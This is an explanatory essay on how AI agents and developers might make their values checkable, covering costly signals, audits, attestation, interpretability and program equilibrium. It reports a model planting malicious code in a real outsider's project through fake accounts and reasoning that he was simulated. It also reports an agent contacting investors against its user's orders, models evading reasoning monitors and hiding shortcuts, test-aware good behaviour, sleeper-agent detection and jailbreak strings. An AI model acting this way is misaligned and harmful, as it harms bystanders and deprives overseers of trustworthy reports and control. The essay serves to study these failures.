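This is less than 3 whenever r is more than a third. If the agent keeps half its power, for example, it loses 2.5 by making the gesture, so the gesture is worth faking.

The observer would repeat Dean Acheson's mistake if it treated every refusal to give up rights as proof of hostility. Suppose 10% of agents are hostile, and 30% of the benign ones need their rights for work, as an agent that makes backups might. Out of 1,000 agents, 100 hostile and 270 benign ones keep their rights, so an agent that keeps them is only 27% likely to be hostile.

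### A convincing signal can leave its sender exposed

The example assumed that the other agent would not exploit the gesture. If it did, an agent without administrator rights might be unable to defend itself. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only in the narrow circumstances where offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart and neither offence nor defence has much of an advantage.

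Extending the example shows why. Let s be the chance that the counterpart is hostile. In that case the sender gains no trust and suffers an extra loss L when the counterpart attacks. Giving up the rights is then worth 3(1 − s) − 1 − Ls to a benign agent, so it will do so only if

s ≤ 2 / (3 + L)

| Situation | Value of a strike to a hostile agent | Its cost of giving up the rights | Loss (L) to a benign sender if attacked | Does the signal convince? | Highest risk a benign sender will accept |
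|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence is much easier than attack | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | No, because hostile agents send it too | 50% |
| Attack is much easier than defence | 3 | 4 | 17 | Yes | 10% |
| Neither is easier, and the sender gives up only the power to attack | 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 50% |

In the first situation, every agent already has good backups, so giving up the power to strike reveals little about an agent's intentions. To convince anyone, an agent would have to give up its backups as well, which would bring the danger back. Montgomery made this point about states: when defence has the advantage, they all adopt defensive forces, and only large concessions reveal which ones are benign. In the second situation the signal is informative, but a benign agent that sees a 15% risk won't send it.

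Only the third offers a good way out. An administrator could split the rights so that an agent can give up the power to revoke others' access while keeping the power to restore its own files. Many systems give both powers to the same account, which makes it needlessly hard for agents to reassure each other.

Montgomery's cases include troop cuts by two Soviet leaders, which fit this pattern fairly well. Khrushchev cut the Soviet army by around two million men in the late 1950s, but he was relying more on nuclear weapons at the time, and the cuts did little to calm Western governments. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a smaller cut of 500,000 men, including the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed those tanks, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal still protected the country from attack, so Gorbachev could give up much of his offensive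 power and stay safe.

### What costs an AI agent anything?

A costly signal works only if whoever decides to send it also bears the loss. A government that dismantles its tanks gives up some of its own military strength. When an AI agent sends such a signal, one party may make the decision, another may bear the loss, and a third may benefit.

Anthropic points out that an owner can repurpose an agent at will or fork it (run a second copy from the same starting point). One copy can then give up its rights while another keeps them under a different name, as with the hidden second account but on a larger scale. Giving up rights therefore works as a signal only if it covers every copy the owner controls.

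Lack of memory can also keep a benign agent from signaling its intentions. An agent that forgets everything at the end of a task gains little from being trusted next week, unless it cares about its owner or later copies of itself. If trust is worth only 0.5 to it, even a benign agent won't give up 1 to send a signal that earns trust. Its owner can order it to send the signal anyway, but then the signal reveals the owner's intentions, which may differ from the agent's.

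These problems affect the possible signals differently.

**Surrendering permissions** is the most reliable gesture. If an agent cannot lock anyone out, its counterpart is safe from a lockout, whatever the agent values and whoever bore the loss of the permission. The counterpart still has to confirm that the permission is gone and that no copy of the agent still has it.

**Open logs** reduce a benign agent's privacy somewhat and deprive a hostile agent of the advantage of surprise. A record of an agent's commands is good evidence if the agent can't edit it, but a record of its reasoning is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

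**Staked resources** are money or computing time that an agent loses if it is caught misbehaving. Suppose an agent gains $200 by cheating, keeps the money even if caught, and is caught a quarter of the time. A stake above $800 then makes cheating unprofitable on average. This should deter an owner who cares about money, but not a hijacker risking somebody else's stake or a misaligned agent that doesn't mind its owner's losses. So a stake mainly helps screen out dishonest owners.

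**A track record** is persuasive only if a hostile agent would have cheated by now. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is hostile, and a hostile agent would cheat in one dealing out of ten. Ten clean dealings lower that chance to 8%, and thirty lower it to 1%. But if a hostile agent would wait for one large prize and cheat in only one small dealing out of a thousand, thirty clean dealings lower the chance only to 19.5%.

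An owner who can discard an agent's identity can also manufacture a clean record. A hostile agent that cheats one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten dealings without cheating. If an owner starts five such agents, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so, and the owner can then delete the others and present the one with the clean record. An observer who sees only that record, rather than all five, will trust the agent far too much.

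### Do an agent's stated values predict its conduct?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and it tried to plant malicious code in a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to press him to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

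AISI's researchers then compared what the model said with what it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, when it was working from a summary of its own earlier progress. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model carry on, with another program simulating the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

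After about four added facts about who would get hurt, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and it attacked in all 25 runs even with all 16 facts in place. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An observer who questioned this model about the harm would have received correct answers, but would have been wrong to rely on them to predict its behavior. The model wasn't lying. It seems to have known the right answer without being guided by it while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good values may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have the training data to check this.

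Six of the seven models compared often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued on weak grounds that he was part of the exercise. In about nine answers out of ten, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the setting was fake, although it was 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It would also mislead anyone reading an open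 log, because it makes the attack look harmless.

Reassurance about an agent's values doesn't rule out an attack. An agent that has no wish to harm anyone real may still attack another agent because it has convinced itself that the other is part of a test. Models can form this kind of mistaken belief outside tests too, since OpenAI found that models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

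### What does good conduct in a test show?

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
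| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but they probably don't deserve the same trust. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. It might go ahead if it became more capable or the attack became easier. These reasons are only a rough guide, since the models reported them and they were often mixed.

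The newer Claude models may also have behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its values might be being tested, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

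Alignment tests are becoming less informative. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety report published with GPT-6.2, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores amount to a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

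Passing a test is weaker evidence of good intentions the more often a hostile agent would recognise the test. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is hostile. A benign agent passes every test, while a hostile one attacks in 60% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of those it recognises.

| Share of tests a hostile agent recognises | Suspicion after one pass | Suspicion after ten passes |
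|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 19% | 12% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Running more tests helps only if the agent fails to recognise some of them. Reading its reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test may not be enough. OpenAI warns that a model may stop writing such thoughts in a readable form as training continues.

Tests that a model can't recognise are possible, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) described test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Later models may be harder to fool.

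An observer should let a failed test raise its suspicion more than a passed test lowers it. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which could make its attacks seem like harmless play, but Mythos 5 was just as willing to call a real person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

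### Spotting the liar

The receiving agent also has to tell good evidence from bad. In August 2026 Anthropic tested how well its models do this. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted programs, called scouts, that each reported on part of that world, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

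The overlap made the liar detectable. If two scouts contradict each other about the speed of a road, either could be lying. If one of them then contradicts a third, and there is only one liar, the scout in both disputes must be lying. A listener that keeps track of the contradictions can ignore that scout from then on, while one that averages all four reports will continue to be misled.

As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's route choices stayed about 85% accurate, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better in all the scenarios Anthropic tried.

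A second experiment shows why making agents more suspicious could backfire. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while each fact pointing to the right one was known to only one agent. The group could succeed only if its members shared what they knew and believed one another. Groups of Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of episodes, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

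A listener that distrusted anyone who disagreed with the majority would catch many liars in the first experiment, but in the second it would dismiss the agent it needed to hear. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering an agent's overall level of trust would fix one failure but worsen the other, so trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

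An agent judging a suspect's claim of innocence should give little weight to the claim, which the suspect has every reason to make, and more weight to any details that others could check. An accusation from a single third agent also deserves a hearing, even if everyone else vouches for the suspect, because it may contain checkable details too.

Mythos 5 did best in both of these experiments but reasoned worst about the maintainer. This may be because it had no reason to prefer one scout's report to another's, whereas admitting that the maintainer was real would have blocked its way of finishing the task. An agent that is good at catching other agents' lies may therefore still misjudge a rival when it would benefit from the rival being guilty.

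## How could developers make their agents' values checkable by others?

An agent that benefits from finding its rival guilty is a poor judge of that rival, so agents need evidence that doesn't depend on either side's goodwill. Developers could supply some of this evidence. An agent's values are legible if outsiders can check them without taking the word of the agent or its developer. No agent's values are fully legible yet, but several partial checks exist.

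### Which agent is this?

Evidence about an agent is useless to a counterpart unless the counterpart can tell that it is dealing with that agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone about to deal with the instance could then look up information attached to its ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls this information an agent card, and notes that other agents, as well as people, may need to see the identifier.

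According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an ID could also carry a safety report or a certificate, and could link an agent to the subagents it creates. An agent that split a harmful job among five subagents could not claim they were unrelated to it. But attackers can steal IDs or use them to target particular agents.

Agents from different companies also need IDs that work outside their owners' systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, valid only within one organisation's domain, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If the home organisation keeps a record linking the two, it can confirm to outsiders that the agent exists. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, has agents publish a card that lists their name, skills and login requirements, but not their values.

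A card can also be wrong about the software behind it. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that reports what it is running:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model and its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the files.
2. The chip loads the software into a sealed area of memory and computes the fingerprint again.
3. The chip signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in.
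4. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

Apple has used this method since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for its devices. An iPhone sends data only to servers that can show they are running software Apple has made public.

A chip's signed reports are vulnerable to the owner of the machine, who may have the most reason to cheat. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to tap a server's memory and extract the keys that Intel's chips use to sign their reports, which made it possible to forge them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the chip. It can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but it is slow to produce. In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far fewer than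 leading models have.

Neither method shows what the model values. A hostile model has a fingerprint too, and a model hijacked by a malicious web page keeps the same fingerprint.

Identity checks can still prevent conflict. With the four doubts about a counterpart at 5% each, an agent was only 81% sure that nothing was wrong. If a signed record of the counterpart's instructions removed one of those doubts, the agent would be about 86% sure, enough to hold back if its trust threshold were 85%.

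### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe the values the two companies want their models to have. A careless developer could publish the same words, so such a document is weak evidence of any agent's actual values. It is more useful as a standard to test agents against.

Ahmed and colleagues ran such a test in *SpecEval* (2025). They turned six developers' published guidelines into more than 100 statements, wrote prompts to probe each one, and had the developers' own models judge whether 16 models complied. Compliance rates differed by up to 20 percentage points between providers. The test was lenient because a developer's model might share the blind spots of the model it judged.

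Vague guidelines are one reason agents' values are hard to check. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models scenarios in which two legitimate values conflicted, such as business success and fairness. The models' responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times more likely to break OpenAI's own rules when they disagreed strongly with one another. The models used as judges also often interpreted the rules differently.

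That matters for agents under suspicion, because an agent deciding whether to intervene against another must weigh conflicting values. Two agents from one developer could read the same document and reach different decisions. In the fictional workplaces that Lynch and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 wrote to investors against its user's orders, even though OpenAI's rules told models not to enforce the law.

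The documents also change. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, but an agent running on an older model learned the older rules. A counterpart therefore needs to know which version applied when the developer trained the model, as well as what the current version contains. An agent card could include this information.

### Tests by a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

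| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Putting the operator's instructions before the user's, and keeping secrets | The Claude models matched or slightly beat o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in the comparison |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
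| Avoiding scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it could reason first |

Anthropic also found weaknesses in its half of the exercise. VentureBeat reported that the companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results. Its testers had developed some of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

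The exercise provides little evidence about how either company's agents would treat the other's. Most of OpenAI's tests concerned obedience and honesty towards people. The scheming tests are the most relevant, since an agent that deceives its own developer would probably deceive a stranger too.

A company that tests a rival's model gains if the model looks bad, so its criticism deserves some doubt, but its praise is more convincing than a friendly tester's. That praise is less convincing when the two companies test each other's models, because each can go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. Publishing the prompts and transcripts would let others check for either kind of bias.

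It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to an agreement. Testing across companies has continued in other ways. Lynch and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested models from six developers in 2026. Anthropic has also handed Petri, its open-source tool for testing model behaviour, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that companies will see its results as neutral. A developer can run a tool like this on a rival's public model without asking permission.

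### Auditors inside the company

Outside testers can't see how a developer trained its model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, raised this problem when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about being tested. METR wanted to know whether further training would make such a model better behaved or only better at evading the system that monitored it. It concluded that ordinary testing before release couldn't settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

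Developers have started to give that access. Anthropic made an early attempt in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report. It went further in September 2026, when it announced embedded evaluation in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and can watch a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began receiving such access in October and will publish its risk assessments.

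Government pressure has spread the practice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish and do not include publishing the auditors' findings. No Chinese developer is among the six.

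An audit persuades a rival only if the auditor would have reported bad news. Suppose an auditor catches 70% of hostile agents and wrongly fails 5% of benign ones. An observer who thinks an agent is 20% likely to be hostile would lower that estimate to 7% after the agent passes. If the observer also thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor would pass anything its client wanted, the estimate falls only to 14%.

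Doubts about evaluators' independence are reasonable. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes wider questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

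Control over publication is also in dispute. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought a large say over what reviewers could make public, weeks after promising to let them work freely. Anthropic replied that established reviewers decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes only secret details, and that reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts. An observer could use such disclosures to give a heavily cut report less weight than a complete one.

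Agreed standards would make audits from different companies comparable. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

Agents could check audit results themselves if auditors tied the results to specific models. An auditor would test a model and sign a statement containing the results and the model's fingerprint. An agent running that model would present the statement, and its hardware would confirm that its model matched the fingerprint. Its counterpart could check both in less than a second without learning anything else about the model. Any update to the model would change the fingerprint and invalidate the statement, so auditors would have to audit each new version. The statement would also cover only the conditions they tested, which may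 not include the instructions the agent is following.

### Reading a model's workings

Tests show how a model behaves, and interpretability research tries to find out why. Nobody can read a model's goals directly from its weights. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the model's activity into thousands or millions of features. Researchers try to label each feature from the texts that activate it. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes.

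Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools could expose a hidden goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even where that system rewarded the wrong things, and to hide this aim. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data and found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model, which is normally all a rival company can do.

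Developers might also use interpretability to detect when an agent turns hostile. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers studied models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. A simple formula based on the difference could then detect when the model was about to misbehave. Given one such moment and one innocent moment, the formula correctly identified which was which more than 99% of the time.

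In both experiments the researchers planted the fault themselves. A goal that emerges by accident during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Features are also ambiguous, since one linked to deception may be active when a model is lying or when it is writing a detective story.

Inspecting a model's internals has already corrected conclusions drawn from tests. In Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on suspecting that it was being tested. However, no published method can yet list all of a model's goals, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong can't rule out a goal that the tools missed.

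### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone can read it without special tools, but it may not be the reasoning that produced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

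Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so some of the apparent improvement came from the model not disclosing them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

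More concealment makes clean reasoning weaker evidence that an agent took no shortcut. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent took one, reasoning that mentions no shortcut lowers the estimate to about 3% at the lower rate of concealment and about 8% at the higher rate. The observer can't tell from the reasoning alone which rate applies, because it depends on how the developer trained the model. An embedded auditor could confirm that a developer had not penalised written reasoning, which would make every log from its agents more useful to others.

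Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary and kept the full text private, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

### Agents that read each other's code

All the checks so far produce evidence about values. Agents that can read each other's code could do without that evidence, because each could make its conduct depend on the other's program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined two players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. If both players hold back, each scores 3, and if both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the other scores 0.

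A player can submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, attack." If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one of them switches to a different program, it is attacked and gets at most 1. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even though both players would attack a restrained counterpart if they could get away with it. This lets two hostile agents keep the peace without trusting each other's values.

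To produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a player's commitment has to depend on what the other player commits to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that a one-sided commitment, such as an ordinary promise, fails because the other player can exploit whoever makes it.

Tennenholtz's program is brittle, since one extra space in the other program's text makes it attack. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, holds back if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it, and otherwise attacks.

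Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, which runs as follows in plain terms:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot holds back against FairBot".
2. FairBot's rule is to hold back if it finds a proof of P. So anyone who reads the code can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true".
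3. Löb's theorem establishes that whenever a logical system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it and holds back.

No program can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound, because a sound system can't prove that an attacker will hold back. FairBot also cooperates with programs whose text differs from its own. But it holds back against a program that always holds back, even though it would score higher by attacking. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that attacks such programs but still cooperates with FairBot.

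These proofs assume unlimited time to search, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to programs with limited resources. Rival developers are also unlikely to write the same program, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) examines whether different cooperative programs cooperate with each other.

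### Why neural networks don't fit

FairBot's code is only a few lines long, so a proof about it can cover every line. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can prove a statement as broad as "this model will not sabotage its counterpart". The model's answers may also vary between runs, and they depend on everything it has read so far. Even defining restraint is hard when an agent can issue any command.

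Running the other program is easier than proving things about it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response, but with a small probability holds back without simulating anything. If both players use this program, each simulation starts another until one program holds back without simulating, and every program in the chain then copies that restraint. If the probability is 1%, the chain lasts about 100 steps on average, and an agent that always attacks would average 1.04 points against the program, compared with the 3 it would get from peace.

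In principle, agents built on neural networks could check each other by simulation, but each would need a complete, runnable copy of the other, including its instructions and recent inputs. The real agent may also notice that it is not in a simulation and behave differently from its copy.

A more practical option is to have ordinary code, rather than a neural network, make the critical decision. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* explores agents whose strategies are readable source code that a language model interprets. Two companies could similarly place a short program between their agents and a shared server to stop either agent from revoking the other's access without an administrator's approval. People can check a program that short, and hardware attestation can show that it is running. The program restricts only the actions it controls, so the agents could still deceive each other or fight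 elsewhere.

### What openness costs

Reading a rival's code requires someone to reveal it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Stan reports that companies feared even trusted reviewers embedded with them could take secrets to competitors, and that ideas under discussion included having staff watch the reviewers and banning them from working at two labs at once.

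Openness also helps attackers. Someone who has a model's weights can search privately for inputs that make it misbehave. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on models whose weights were private. An agent that published its weights to reassure others could make itself easier to hijack, which would give them a new reason to fear it.

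The same problem arises when an AI gives a defender advice that an attacker can also read. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a broad class of zero-sum games, advice good enough to give the defender its best strategy also lets the attacker work out its best attack, because that attack is much easier to find once the best defence is known.

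Selective openness can do better than revealing everything or nothing. In one of their games there are four equally likely situations. Knowing the true situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. Telling both sides everything or telling them nothing gives the defender a one-half chance of winning. Revealing the situation only when it favours the defender raises that chance to three quarters, because the attacker can do no better than guess in the other cases.

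But the ability to disclose can harm the party it is meant to help. In another of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets.

| Attacker's choice | Strong defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Weak defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
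|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An attacker that can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants to help, it will always reveal a strong defender, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Mattsson and colleagues note that the AI could avoid this by committing in advance to always stay silent.

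The example concerns strength, but something similar could happen with values. Suppose 20% of agents are hostile and no agent can prove its values. An agent with a trust threshold of two thirds holds back against a stranger, assuming that benign strangers hold back too. Then a new method lets 70% of benign agents prove that they are benign. The rest can't, perhaps because their developers can't afford an audit or won't risk their trade secrets. Out of 1,000 agents, 200 hostile and 240 benign ones now offer no proof, so an agent without proof is only 55% likely to be benign. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the first agent attacks. The new method protects 560 benign agents but exposes the other 240 to attacks they would not have faced before.

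Full openness can also show a hostile agent how much aggression another agent will forgive. In the repeated game with the same payoffs, a single attack benefits the attacker if the victim forgives more than a third of attacks. An agent that forgives 40% might be safe while nobody knows this, but a rival that can read the figure in its code can exploit it.

### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way to avoid some of these drawbacks in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2023). An agent reveals private information only to a counterpart whose program commits it to using the information in an agreed way. They prove that agents with this ability can, under certain conditions, reach efficient outcomes without an outside mediator. In some cases, agents can cooperate fully with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

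Agents A and B fought over 100 hours of computing time because B underestimated A's strength. B would leave A at most 40 hours, while A expected 50 from a fight it would win 60% of the time. Suppose A could prove its strength by opening its logs, but the logs would also reveal a flaw that cuts its chance of winning to 40%. B could then leave A only about 30 hours.

With conditional disclosure, A opens its logs only if B's program commits to giving A 60 hours and keeping 40 whenever the logs show that A would have won a fight 60% of the time. Both have a reason to agree even though neither trusts the other, because A gets 60 hours instead of 50, and B gets 40 instead of the 30 it would actually have got from fighting.

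A must be able to read enough of B's program to know that the commitment is real, and B must be unable to change it after seeing the logs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that revealing source code may be impractical, and that agents' commitments may be incompatible. Companies could avoid showing each other their code by giving both programs to a third party or to attested hardware, which would read the logs, announce the split and delete everything else. They would still have to trust the third party or the hardware's manufacturer, but neither would have to trust the other's agent.
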